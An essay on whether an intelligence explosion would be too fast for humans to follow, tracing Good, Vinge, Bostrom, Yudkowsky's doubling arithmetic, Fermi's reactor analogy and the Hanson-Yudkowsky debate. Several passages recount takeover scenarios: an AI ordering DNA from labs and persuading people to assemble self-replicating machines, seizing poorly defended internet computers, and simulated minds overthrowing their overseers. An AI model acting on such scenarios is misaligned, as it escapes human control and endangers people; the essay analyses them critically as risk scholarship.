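# Whether an intelligence explosion would be too fast for humans to follow, and the comparison with the emergence of humanity

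## What it means for a change in AI to be too fast to follow

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which use their greater ability to make further improvements. This feedback, called recursive self-improvement, would eventually produce superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field.

People have argued since the 1960s about whether an intelligence explosion could start and how long it would take. Part of that argument is about whether the change could happen too quickly for the people living through it to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, holds that it could, and he compares it with the arrival of humans, which was sudden on the timescale of evolution. It is easy to confuse how fast AI improves with whether people can notice the change, understand it and do something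 about it.

### Good's argument and Vinge's clock

The statistician I. J. Good had most of the idea of an intelligence explosion by 1962. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. He therefore guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a baby would then cost many times more, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which a note defines as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. Good pictured medicine making giant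 strides every month, and he put the date at 1978. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and guessed that it did not.

The version that everyone quotes came soon after, in a chapter that some writers date to 1965 and others to 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he was hardly writing to frighten anyone off. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, an essay on the dangers of advanced machines, reproduce the central passage. It has four steps:

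1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

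The third step relies on Good's unstated assumption that, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. That assumption seems fair. The fourth step also requires the gains to continue and to stay large enough to matter. Good's four steps include no timescale, so they are consistent with both fast and slow progress. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine needs half the time of the one before. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total stays under four years however many generations there are. If every generation takes two years instead, ten generations take twenty years, and people have time to examine each machine before the next one arrives.

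Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He expected rapid change by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions only by trying them in the world. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. From the human point of view, the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

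Vinge writes that the change will happen "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but the durations in his essay vary a good deal. He mentions a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours, and he wonders what the world would look like a month or two after the event, "or a day or two". He also expects developments that people had thought a million years away to arrive within the next century. He is more definite about the date, saying that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

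Vinge also thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, a claim that does not depend on any of these figures. He imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. Yet he expected plenty of signs beforehand. Automation would reach increasingly high-level jobs, radical ideas would spread faster, and the notion of a coming singularity (his word for the point at which old models of the world stop working) would become commonplace. People could therefore discuss the singularity for decades and still not recognise when it began.

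### How long a takeoff lasts and how smoothly it runs

Writers on the subject use "takeoff" to mean the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human level. A takeoff is discontinuous if at some point AI jumps well above what the earlier trend predicted, and continuous otherwise. Continuity is separate from duration, which is how long the takeoff lasts.

A takeoff can be very fast without any jump. If AI ability, on some agreed measure, doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, and anyone who plotted the first three months on a logarithmic scale would find every later point on the same straight line. A slower real trend has the same shape. The cognitive labour that AI models supply is growing more than twentyfold a year, according to *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. At twentyfold a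 year, it doubles in a little under three months and grows a thousandfold in a bit over two years. This figure measures the total amount of work, not how clever any one system is. A takeoff could also include a jump and still be slow overall, if a breakthrough lifted AI far above its trend overnight and decades of slow progress followed.

Continuous change is easier to keep up with because people who track it can see more change coming. But they may have little time to respond. If the measure they track doubles every month, an official who needs three months of data to believe the trend will have seen an eightfold increase by then.

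In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose these classes because they differ in what people could do in response. A slow takeoff would give societies time to train new experts, try one approach after another and negotiate treaties. A moderate one would give them some chance to respond, but mostly with the institutions and security systems they already have. In a fast one, he thought, humanity's fate would depend on preparations it had already made, and people might notice nothing unusual before it was too late.

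Many writers classify takeoffs more loosely than Bostrom does. They call a takeoff fast, or hard, if it lasts minutes to months, and slow, or soft, if it lasts years or decades, which splits his middle category in two. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead.

Bostrom also offered a formula for what sets the speed:

dI/dt = O / R

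Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimization power, the effort that goes into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Human engineers supply it at first, and the system may supply more and more of it later. R is recalcitrance, how hard it is to make the system smarter with a given amount of effort. Recalcitrance rises when researchers have used up the easy improvements, and it falls when one improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain.

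*Superintelligence 6* lists the equation as true by definition, so what it implies depends on how O and R behave. For O, the important point is what Bostrom called the crossover, after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. The guide applies this idea to Google. If Google made its search engine a radical 10% faster, its employees, who spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, would save 0.05% of their time, and Google would make its next improvements about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but negligible, so Google is nowhere near the crossover.

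Past the crossover, O grows along with I. In the simplest case the two are equal, and three assumptions about R then give three quite different futures:

- If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.
- If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence climbs in a straight line, self-improvement and all.
- If R falls in proportion as I rises, the rate of growth goes as the square of I, and the curve shoots to infinity at a finite date. No physical system can do that, so the equation must stop applying somewhere on the way up.

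Bostrom expected optimization power to increase during a takeoff and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. But his formula has no term for human observers, so dI/dt alone is not enough to determine whether anyone would keep up.

### Four ways of failing to follow

People may not notice when an AI starts to improve quickly. Bostrom described an AI with two parts, one holding specialised techniques for particular problems and the other able to reason in general. The system always uses whichever part has the better answer. While the general part is weaker, it can keep improving without raising the performance of the whole system. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system suddenly starts to improve quickly. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* objected that this example shows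 only how observers could mistake easy progress for hard progress. That weakens the example as an argument about speed, but such a mistake is still a reason people might not notice the change coming. There may also be no single event to notice. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Quickly, There's No Time* that recursive self-improvement has no fixed starting time, though one can still speak of a point at which it has clearly begun.

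People can also see a change clearly without understanding it. Everyone can agree that AI systems have become far more capable while nobody can explain how they reach their answers or predict what they will be able to do next. Good came close to this point in a note to his 1962 essay, where he suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. By September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, was warning that AI was evolving so rapidly that humans found it increasingly difficult to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). A machine can be hard to understand at any pace of change, but faster change leaves less time to study one system before the next replaces it.

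People may also understand what is happening too late to respond. Whether they do depends on how long the change takes compared with the response. A two-year takeoff is too fast for a treaty that needs five years of negotiation, but slow for a company that can switch off a server in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. A legislature would then have only those few years to absorb it. More than twenty researchers, among them Pachocki, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a similar warning in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports their view that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or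 less, and that the chance to act may be gone once the process begins.

Finally, the evidence may be visible only inside a few organizations. Bostrom thought that in a moderate takeoff a small group of insiders might keep developments secret. This partly happened in late 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted data from the public report. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, attributes critics' complaints about a lack of rigour largely to those redactions. Asking whether "humans" are following the change makes little sense in this situation, because some people may be following it closely while everyone else has to guess.

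Whether people notice a change does not depend only on its speed. Vinge thought that better networks and interfaces were gradually raising their users' effective intelligence, and that in most cases the developers did not recognise that they were doing this. AI's progress in mathematics, by contrast, has been both fast and visible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and says that in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous questions that carry a million-dollar prize. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an economics blog post that quotes him, observes that everyone agrees AI is improving at a steady, rapid rate, and that nobody counts those three years as an intelligence explosion.

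As of late 2026, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors, Patel, and Christiano are among those who think an explosion may be close. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano long believed in a gradual takeoff but now sees a risk of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI research runs into diminishing returns, which makes an explosion less likely or further off.

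## Yudkowsky's claim that the change could outrun its witnesses, 1996 to 2008

Good gave no timescale for his intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky proposed one in 1996, while still a teenager, in an online essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years, and he asked what would happen once AIs were doing the research behind those doublings. AIs as capable as human researchers would take two years to achieve the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast on the new chips, so the second would take one year. The next would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

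### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The times halve as they did in the earlier example of machines designing their successors, so they again add up to a finite total:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 48 months

After each doubling, the time left in the series equals the time that the doubling itself took.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Speed afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
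| 1st | 24 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 12 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 16 times |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 32 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

Someone living through this would find most of it fairly slow. The first doubling takes two of the four years, and by month 45 the machines are only sixteen times faster than at the start. If a government reviewed the matter every quarter and met in month 45, every doubling from the fifth onwards would happen before its next meeting in month 48, when the series ends.

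The total is finite because Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking, two years as the researchers experience time. If each doubling instead takes g times as much thinking as the one before, and the researchers are twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes g/2 times as much calendar time as the last. The total is then 24 / (1 − g/2) months, as long as g is below 2. That gives Yudkowsky's four years when g is 1 and eight years when g is 1.5. When g is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did when people were doing the work. When g is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

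He also assumed that only thinking takes time, although somebody has to manufacture the faster chips. If manufacturing adds a fixed three months to each doubling, the total time is no longer finite. The doublings take 27 months, 15 months, 9 months and so on, approaching three months each. Reaching a million times the original speed then takes about nine years instead of just under four. Later models of AI research include bottlenecks of this kind. Even with this delay, speed would eventually increase about sixteenfold every year, which few institutions could keep up with.

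The essay therefore shows that feedback can compress an enormous amount of change into a short final period, if the work doesn't get much harder and nothing physical delays it. It gives little reason to think those conditions hold. Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) acknowledged that his thoughts about life after the singularity were "a series of educated guesses".

### A year every 31 seconds

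No real machine can double its speed forever, so it matters how many doublings physics allows. In an interview that the mathematician John Baez published in 2011, Yudkowsky estimated that a mind at least a million times faster than a human one ought to be physically possible. A millionfold speedup is about twenty doublings. (Baez conducted the interview in autumn 2010, as he mentions in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, a forum discussion of it.)

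He reached this conclusion by comparing the brain with physical limits. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and transmit signals at about 150 metres a second, two million times slower than light. He considered heat the tightest constraint, because neurons were still more heat-efficient than transistors. Any device must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it irreversibly processes one bit of information, and at room temperature a single synaptic firing gives off about a million times that minimum. A device near the limit could therefore do a million times as many operations as a brain without giving off more heat, and it would not need to be shrunk or cooled.

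A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year roughly every 31 seconds. It would experience 2,500 years, or roughly the time since ancient Greece, in about 22 hours. A sentence that takes a person ten seconds would seem to it to last nearly four months. If its operators slept for eight hours, it would have more than nine hundred years to think.

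The factor of a million is less certain than the arithmetic based on it. The heat comparison treats one synaptic firing as worth about one bit operation. If imitating a firing takes a thousand operations, the factor falls to a thousand, unless the machine draws more power than a brain. The figure is also an estimate of what physics permits, not a prediction of when anyone will build such a machine. Yudkowsky said he was discussing hardware because the brain's hardware is much easier to understand, and that software is probably a lot more important. He saw no reason to think that evolution had found the best design for a general intelligence on its first try.

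But even a thousandfold speed advantage would be very large. *Foyle's Shortform*, a set of forum notes, quotes a speaker who compares it to a video of a train pulling into a subway station, slowed about a thousand times, in which the people look almost like statues. A mind running that much faster would experience a year in just under nine hours. The same speaker imagines people in 1825 who worry about a portal to 2025 but trust their brave soldiers to hold it, until a tank rolls out.

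A mind that runs a million times faster than ours would experience the equivalent of the two hundred years between 1825 and 2025 in an hour and three quarters. But it wouldn't necessarily have a tank by the end, because engineers in that period had to smelt metal, build engines and find out which ones broke, as well as think.

### Whether experiments can keep up with thought

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in his September 2008 essay *Thinkism*, his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example was ageing. Kelly argued that no mind, however clever, could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because the research doesn't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments on living cells and bodies, which grow and age at their own pace. In his view, simulations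 don't get around this, because they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and people then have to check whether it was important.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would finish the thinking in under five minutes but still wait a year for the experiments, so the research would go only ten times faster. To do better, the mind would have to get by with fewer experiments or find quicker ones.

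A reader commenting on a later essay by Kelly took the objection further, writing that an optimal intelligence draws every valid conclusion from the available information and no invalid ones. Such an intelligence could improve only by running faster, the reader argued, and it couldn't know things for which there is no evidence. That seems right as a description of an optimal mind, but it doesn't show how close human scientists are to being optimal, which matters a good deal to the objection.

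Yudkowsky thought they were nowhere near it. He had made the case in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. It answers Kelly's objection, though it wasn't written as a reply to his essay. In the story, a human civilisation much cleverer than ours receives a message from the stars in small pieces, with long waits in between. The people have so much time to think about each piece that they work out a great deal about the senders from very little data. They discover that they are living in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings, whom they eventually outwit and overthrow. The simulated people are meant to represent an AI, and the slow beings outside represent us.

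Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible hypothesis by the third frame, although it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. That claim is about coming up with hypotheses, whereas Kelly's objection is mostly about finding out which one is true, and three frames of an apple won't settle that. Physicists need precise measurements, such as those of the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, to tell general relativity from Newton's theory. Testing hypotheses is harder still in biology, since so much depends on accidents of evolution that nobody could deduce from first principles. The story gives a good reason to expect a very clever mind to need fewer experiments than we do, but not to expect it to need none.

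It is also a story, and Yudkowsky chose how fast each side thinks. A commenter in *That Alien Message The Animation*, a forum discussion of an animated version, was happy to accept the story as a fanciful tale about one way things might go, but objected that it seemed to match what Yudkowsky firmly expected to happen, including an extremely fast takeoff without any warning shots.

In his more serious writing from the same year, the AI has to wait for laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, describes an AI that works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and persuades somebody to mix the vials that come back. The proteins form a primitive machine that builds better machines, and after that the AI no longer depends on people for physical work. Yudkowsky noted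 that some laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would be a wait of about 8,200 years.

So he accepted that the physical world would limit the speed of at least part of the process, and he looked for the fastest route. In the interview with Baez he mentioned a different shortcut, an AI that absorbs "all the poorly defended processing power on the Internet". Such an AI would get more hardware without waiting for anyone to make chips, so it would avoid the three-month delay in the earlier calculation, at least until it ran out of computers to take over.

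Kelly's objection is strongest for medicine and heavy industry. It is weaker for AI research, where the experiment is often a program that runs faster on a faster computer. An AI could therefore improve a lot before it had cured any diseases or built much, and the people watching would see few changes in the world around them while it was getting more capable.

### Fermi's pile

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also uses the first nuclear reactor to argue that the early stages might give little warning. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number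 of further fissions that each fission causes.

If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before and the chain dies out. If k is above 1, each generation is larger and the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. The crew finished the 57th layer at night, with control rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next day Fermi had the last rod withdrawn in steps, and after each one the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said the reading would now keep climbing, which it did.

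The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because some neutrons are released late. Every 100 fissions release about 242 neutrons within a ten-thousandth of a second and about 1.58 more after an average delay of ten seconds, which raises the average time per generation to roughly a tenth of a second. That makes 1,200 generations in two minutes, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase.

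Without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k of 1.0006. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred was delayed, but those few gave the team time to put the rods back.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first is that the speed of research on a technology is different from the speed of the technology once it works. Physicists took years to build the first pile, which then ran on the timescale of nuclear reactions. The second is that a small, steady change in the cause can produce an abrupt change in the effect. An AI whose every improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements differs very little from one whose every improvement leads to 1.0006, but the first process dies out and the second keeps growing. People adding capability to an AI as steadily as the crew stacked graphite could go from one to the other without doing anything unusual.

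I think the second lesson needs a qualification.

Before the pile went critical, the radiation levelled off at a height proportional to 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi knew this formula, so he could tell from the plateaus that the threshold was approaching and announce the result in advance. Someone without the formula would have seen the needle rise and stop several times, and might reasonably have expected it to stop again.

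AI researchers have no such formula. Yudkowsky told Baez that a basic research problem always feels very hard because people look for a solution and don't find one, but that they shouldn't mistake this feeling for knowledge that the solution is far away. A breakthrough might make the rest look easy or reveal another twenty years of work. He said he had no idea when AI would arrive, though his behaviour suggested a median guess of about 2030.

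Passing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast things go afterwards. At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If each round of AI improvement took a month, that would be about 96 years, and people would have plenty of time to follow it. For the change to outrun them, k has to be well above 1 or the rounds have to be very short. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because transistors, like nuclear reactions, are much faster than neurons. Whether k is above 1, and by how much, is a separate question that he later made central to his argument. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a gain in intelligence yields when it is used to improve intelligence. The pile shows what would follow from high returns, but it isn't evidence that AI has them.

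With Baez, Yudkowsky used the pile to illustrate his guess that the first AI to pass some critical threshold of self-improvement "takes all the marbles", because its lead would grow too quickly for anyone else to catch up. If so, people would have no later, slower project to learn from. The 2008 chapter also compares this threshold to the one early humans crossed, and he and Hanson argued over the comparison in a blog debate later that year.

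### What people inside the change would see

In *Peri Singular*, an essay written after Vinge's death, Pesce accepts that a singularity is coming but doubts that it would feel abrupt. He writes that it might seem to arrive overnight when viewed on a geological timescale, but only because one samples so rarely. Viewed day to day, a physical process takes time. Even a phase transition, such as crystals forming in a supersaturated solution, seems sudden only because a long preparation has already finished.

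The pile partly fits this description, since Fermi's team were present throughout the years of preparation. But the doublings that followed were quick by any human standard, even for people who had closely watched the crew stack the graphite. Pesce's argument counts against a takeoff of hours that starts from nothing, but it has less force against one that starts after decades of building data centres.

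Yudkowsky also compared Good's intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip, which falls the rest of the way as soon as it starts to lean. The first part of the fall is also the hardest to see. In *Reuben Adams's Shortform*, Adams tried to date one version of this image because a book had quoted it as a sign of the mood after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and he suspected it was years older. The version on quotation sites is a rewording of a passage on Yudkowsky's own website. People also attribute to him an image of the transition as a snowfall that even its participants fail to see, but no source for it is known.

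In May 2026 Yudkowsky told the Japanese weekly *Shukan Gendai* that people may still be debating whether superintelligence has arrived, but that the last stage will leave no time for debate. This is more specific than claiming that everything will happen too fast, because it allows for a long period in which people can see AI improving and disagree about what to call it. His series from thirty years earlier follows the same pattern. During the first 45 of its 48 months there is time for conferences, hearings and arguments about definitions, but people who wait that long for the arguments to end have only three months left.

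## The comparison with the emergence of humanity, and Hanson's reply, 2008

Yudkowsky worked out his comparison between AI and early humans in November 2008, during a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two shared a blog, where they argued for weeks about whether an AI could "foom", their word for improving its own abilities very quickly. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

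Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its effects would have almost no precedent. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-programmed AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%.

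### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's comparison starts long before humans, with the nine billion years after the Big Bang, which his post "The First World Takeover" describes as a time when almost nothing happened. Stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned longer or brighter did not pass that trait on to later stars. To find an object so well arranged that chance produces it once in a trillion tries, someone would have had to search about a trillion objects.

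Then a molecule began to copy itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the odds of such a molecule forming by accident were one in 10³⁰, and it made ten billion copies, which improved the odds of coming across that pattern to one in 10²⁰. But he thought the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and some of their own faulty copies were better still, so for the first time a success became the starting point for the next attempt.

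He uses a thought experiment to distinguish this search from mere quantity. He imagines replacing the few tons of primitive replicators that existed early on with a few dozen cells from the future, such as a single alga or a roundworm with 302 neurons. Earth would then have much less living matter, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the lost weight would return after a handful of doublings.

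Yudkowsky then imagines a disembodied spirit that has watched the universe up to this point. The spirit might admire the molecule and still expect it to reach the edge of its tidal pool and stop. If someone told the spirit about squirrels, it would think they were crazy, because nothing like a squirrel had ever existed and one would take an absurdly long time to form by accident. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that he would have done better, but he argues that extending past trends would not have helped and that the spirit would have needed to work out where copying with errors leads.

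Hanson replied that he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky really thought the two of them disagreed about anything important in this history. Hanson's only objection was that life had probably begun before the Earth formed. Their argument was about what happened when brains arrived.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

A few days later Yudkowsky posted *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen an intelligence ("including, somehow, themselves") look at the first humans. The Believer suspects that brains and language will start a new era, in which many brains build on each other's work to design complicated things. The Skeptic takes him to mean that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, but the Believer was thinking of something like a thousand times faster.

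The Skeptic objects that there is no evidence for this, since animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years and have never done anything of the kind. The Believer answers that the first replicator had no precedent either, and that the same common sense would have ruled it out too.

That is a fair reply, but the Skeptic's rule has a better record than the dialogue suggests. By Hanson's rough dates, animal brains appeared about 600 million years ago and humans about 2 million years ago. A Skeptic who predicted, at the start of each million years, that brains would not transform the planet during the next million would have been right about 598 times out of 600, but wrong on the occasion that mattered most. A commenter made the related point that the Believer's sense of timing benefits a lot from knowing that humans already exist. If he had spoken at a random earlier date, he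 would have had much less idea how long to wait.

The Skeptic next argues that even if brains can beat natural selection, there has to be a law of diminishing returns. The Believer replies that brains have been getting steadily larger, and that the advantage of further improvements seems to have grown in the human line. The Skeptic attributes this to sexual selection, which would mean that bigger brains spread because they attracted mates. The dialogue doesn't settle the point, which would take fossil and archaeological evidence. Yudkowsky had given a fuller answer in June 2008, writing that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the human line and does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further gain. If so, evolution didn't run into steep diminishing returns while improving brains by mutation and selection. That wouldn't establish whether an AI would run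 into them while rewriting its own code.

The Skeptic asks how brains could search so much faster when it takes millions of tests to find out whether a mutation is any good. The Believer answers "abstraction", meaning that testing one design reveals something about others that nobody has built. The Skeptic asks whether this power comes from a potion or an amulet, but abstraction sounds like magic only to someone who has never seen it. An engineer who watches one bridge collapse knows that similar bridges would fall too, without having to build them. Yudkowsky's own example is that natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

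One of the Skeptic's objections is that brains have no access to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins inside cells. However clever these hominids are, he says, they will only run around the plains "in really optimized patterns until they get tired and fall over". The Believer replies that they will think of a way to make things. When the Skeptic asks how, the Believer repeats his answer, and the Skeptic accuses him of treating brains as magic fairy dust.

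The Skeptic is right that this isn't much of an argument, since the Believer can't name a single step, but he is wrong about what happened. People made tools with their hands, used those tools to make better ones, and eventually built laboratories that produce DNA to order. This took a very long time. Hanson estimates that people and their ancestors foraged for about two million years before anyone farmed, which gives some support to Kelly's objection that thinking alone doesn't get things built. But an AI would start with the factories and laboratories people have already built, so it could skip much of that wait.

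Finally, the Skeptic asks why only the hominids would take off. He argues that chimpanzees split from them only a few million years ago and share 95% of their genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. He also cites Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contributions could ever be worth. He thinks a small addition to a brain might produce a very large increase in its abilities.

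When the Skeptic asks why, the Believer says "Good question" and offers several guesses. Learning during childhood might build up like compound interest, or slightly better abstraction might make search much faster. Perhaps the chimpanzees lacked one essential part. Or perhaps the hominids, unlike the chimpanzees, had started on a series of changes that led to one another. Yudkowsky developed this last idea in his next post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, comparing it to falling up the stairs, where falling up one stair makes you more likely to fall up the next. He suggested that understanding other individuals might have led to better self-understanding, then to language, politics, and selection for wit, "or something", and called this an unoriginal guess.

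The comparison depends on a small difference in brains having had an enormous effect, and Yudkowsky could only guess why it did. Unless we know why, it is hard to tell whether AI systems have a similar threshold ahead of them.

The dialogue's running joke is that even the Believer is much too cautious. His boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

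### What the comparison supports

Yudkowsky never set the comparison out as a formal argument. Put in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection once produced all the complex designs on Earth, and each took hundreds of thousands of years or more.
2. Only a few million years of evolution, which left most of the genome unchanged, separate human brains from chimpanzee brains.
3. Humans went on to design complex things thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and chimpanzees didn't.
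4. An observer who knew only the world before humans would have found a forecast of this absurd.
5. So a small change in whatever does the designing can speed up design enormously, even when nothing in the past suggests that it will.
6. An AI that redesigns itself would be another change in what does the designing.

Therefore an AI that redesigns itself could speed up design enormously, and it is little evidence against this that the idea sounds absurd.

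The fifth step establishes only that a jump can happen, so the argument can't show that one is likely. That would require knowing how often changes of this sort lead to a jump, and the comparison includes only two cases, both of which did. Yudkowsky wrote that between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans, brains grew more sophisticated without changing how evolution worked. If we count every improvement in animal brains over that time as a small change in something that could one day do the designing, nearly all of them failed to produce a jump.

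Readers immediately questioned how much the dialogue proved. One called it "a brilliant parable on behalf of possibility" but said it had no bearing on probability. Another asked how it was anything more than a surface analogy. The reply was that it was a surface analogy, and that if it proved anything, the debate would be over.

Yudkowsky claimed less for the comparison than later writers have. A reader asked him whether the effect of humans on other species was a good guide to the effect of AI on humans. He answered that he chose his analogies carefully, using knowledge from outside them. AIs are not like humans, he wrote, and "their advent won't be like the advent of human intelligence". He meant the comparison mainly to counter absurdity bias, the tendency to reject a forecast because it sounds strange, by showing how surprising intelligence would have seemed to someone without hindsight.

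The comparison is also a poor guide to whether anyone could keep up. Two million years is short for evolution, but it is about a hundred thousand human generations, and no early human could have seen the change. Chimpanzees would still have fallen behind if humans had taken ten times as long, because even then they couldn't have learned to write or farm. *Intelligence Explosion*, a later retelling in an e-book, puts people in the chimpanzees' place, watching a smarter kind of mind take over the world and unable to negotiate with it. That worry is about understanding and power, and it applies to a slow takeoff too.

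### Why nothing leaked to the chimpanzees

Hanson had a different explanation for what happened to the chimpanzees. In a comment on the dialogue, he wrote that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so when early humans stumbled on some key improvement to the brain, chimpanzees could not get it. The improvement could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, inventions also spread through imitation and conversation. Rival languages and customs slow this down, but enough leaks out to limit how far the first people with an innovation can pull ahead. He asked what would stop AI innovations from leaking out and limiting the leader's advantage in the same way.

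Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought Engelbart's team had about as good a chance as any small group could want to pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

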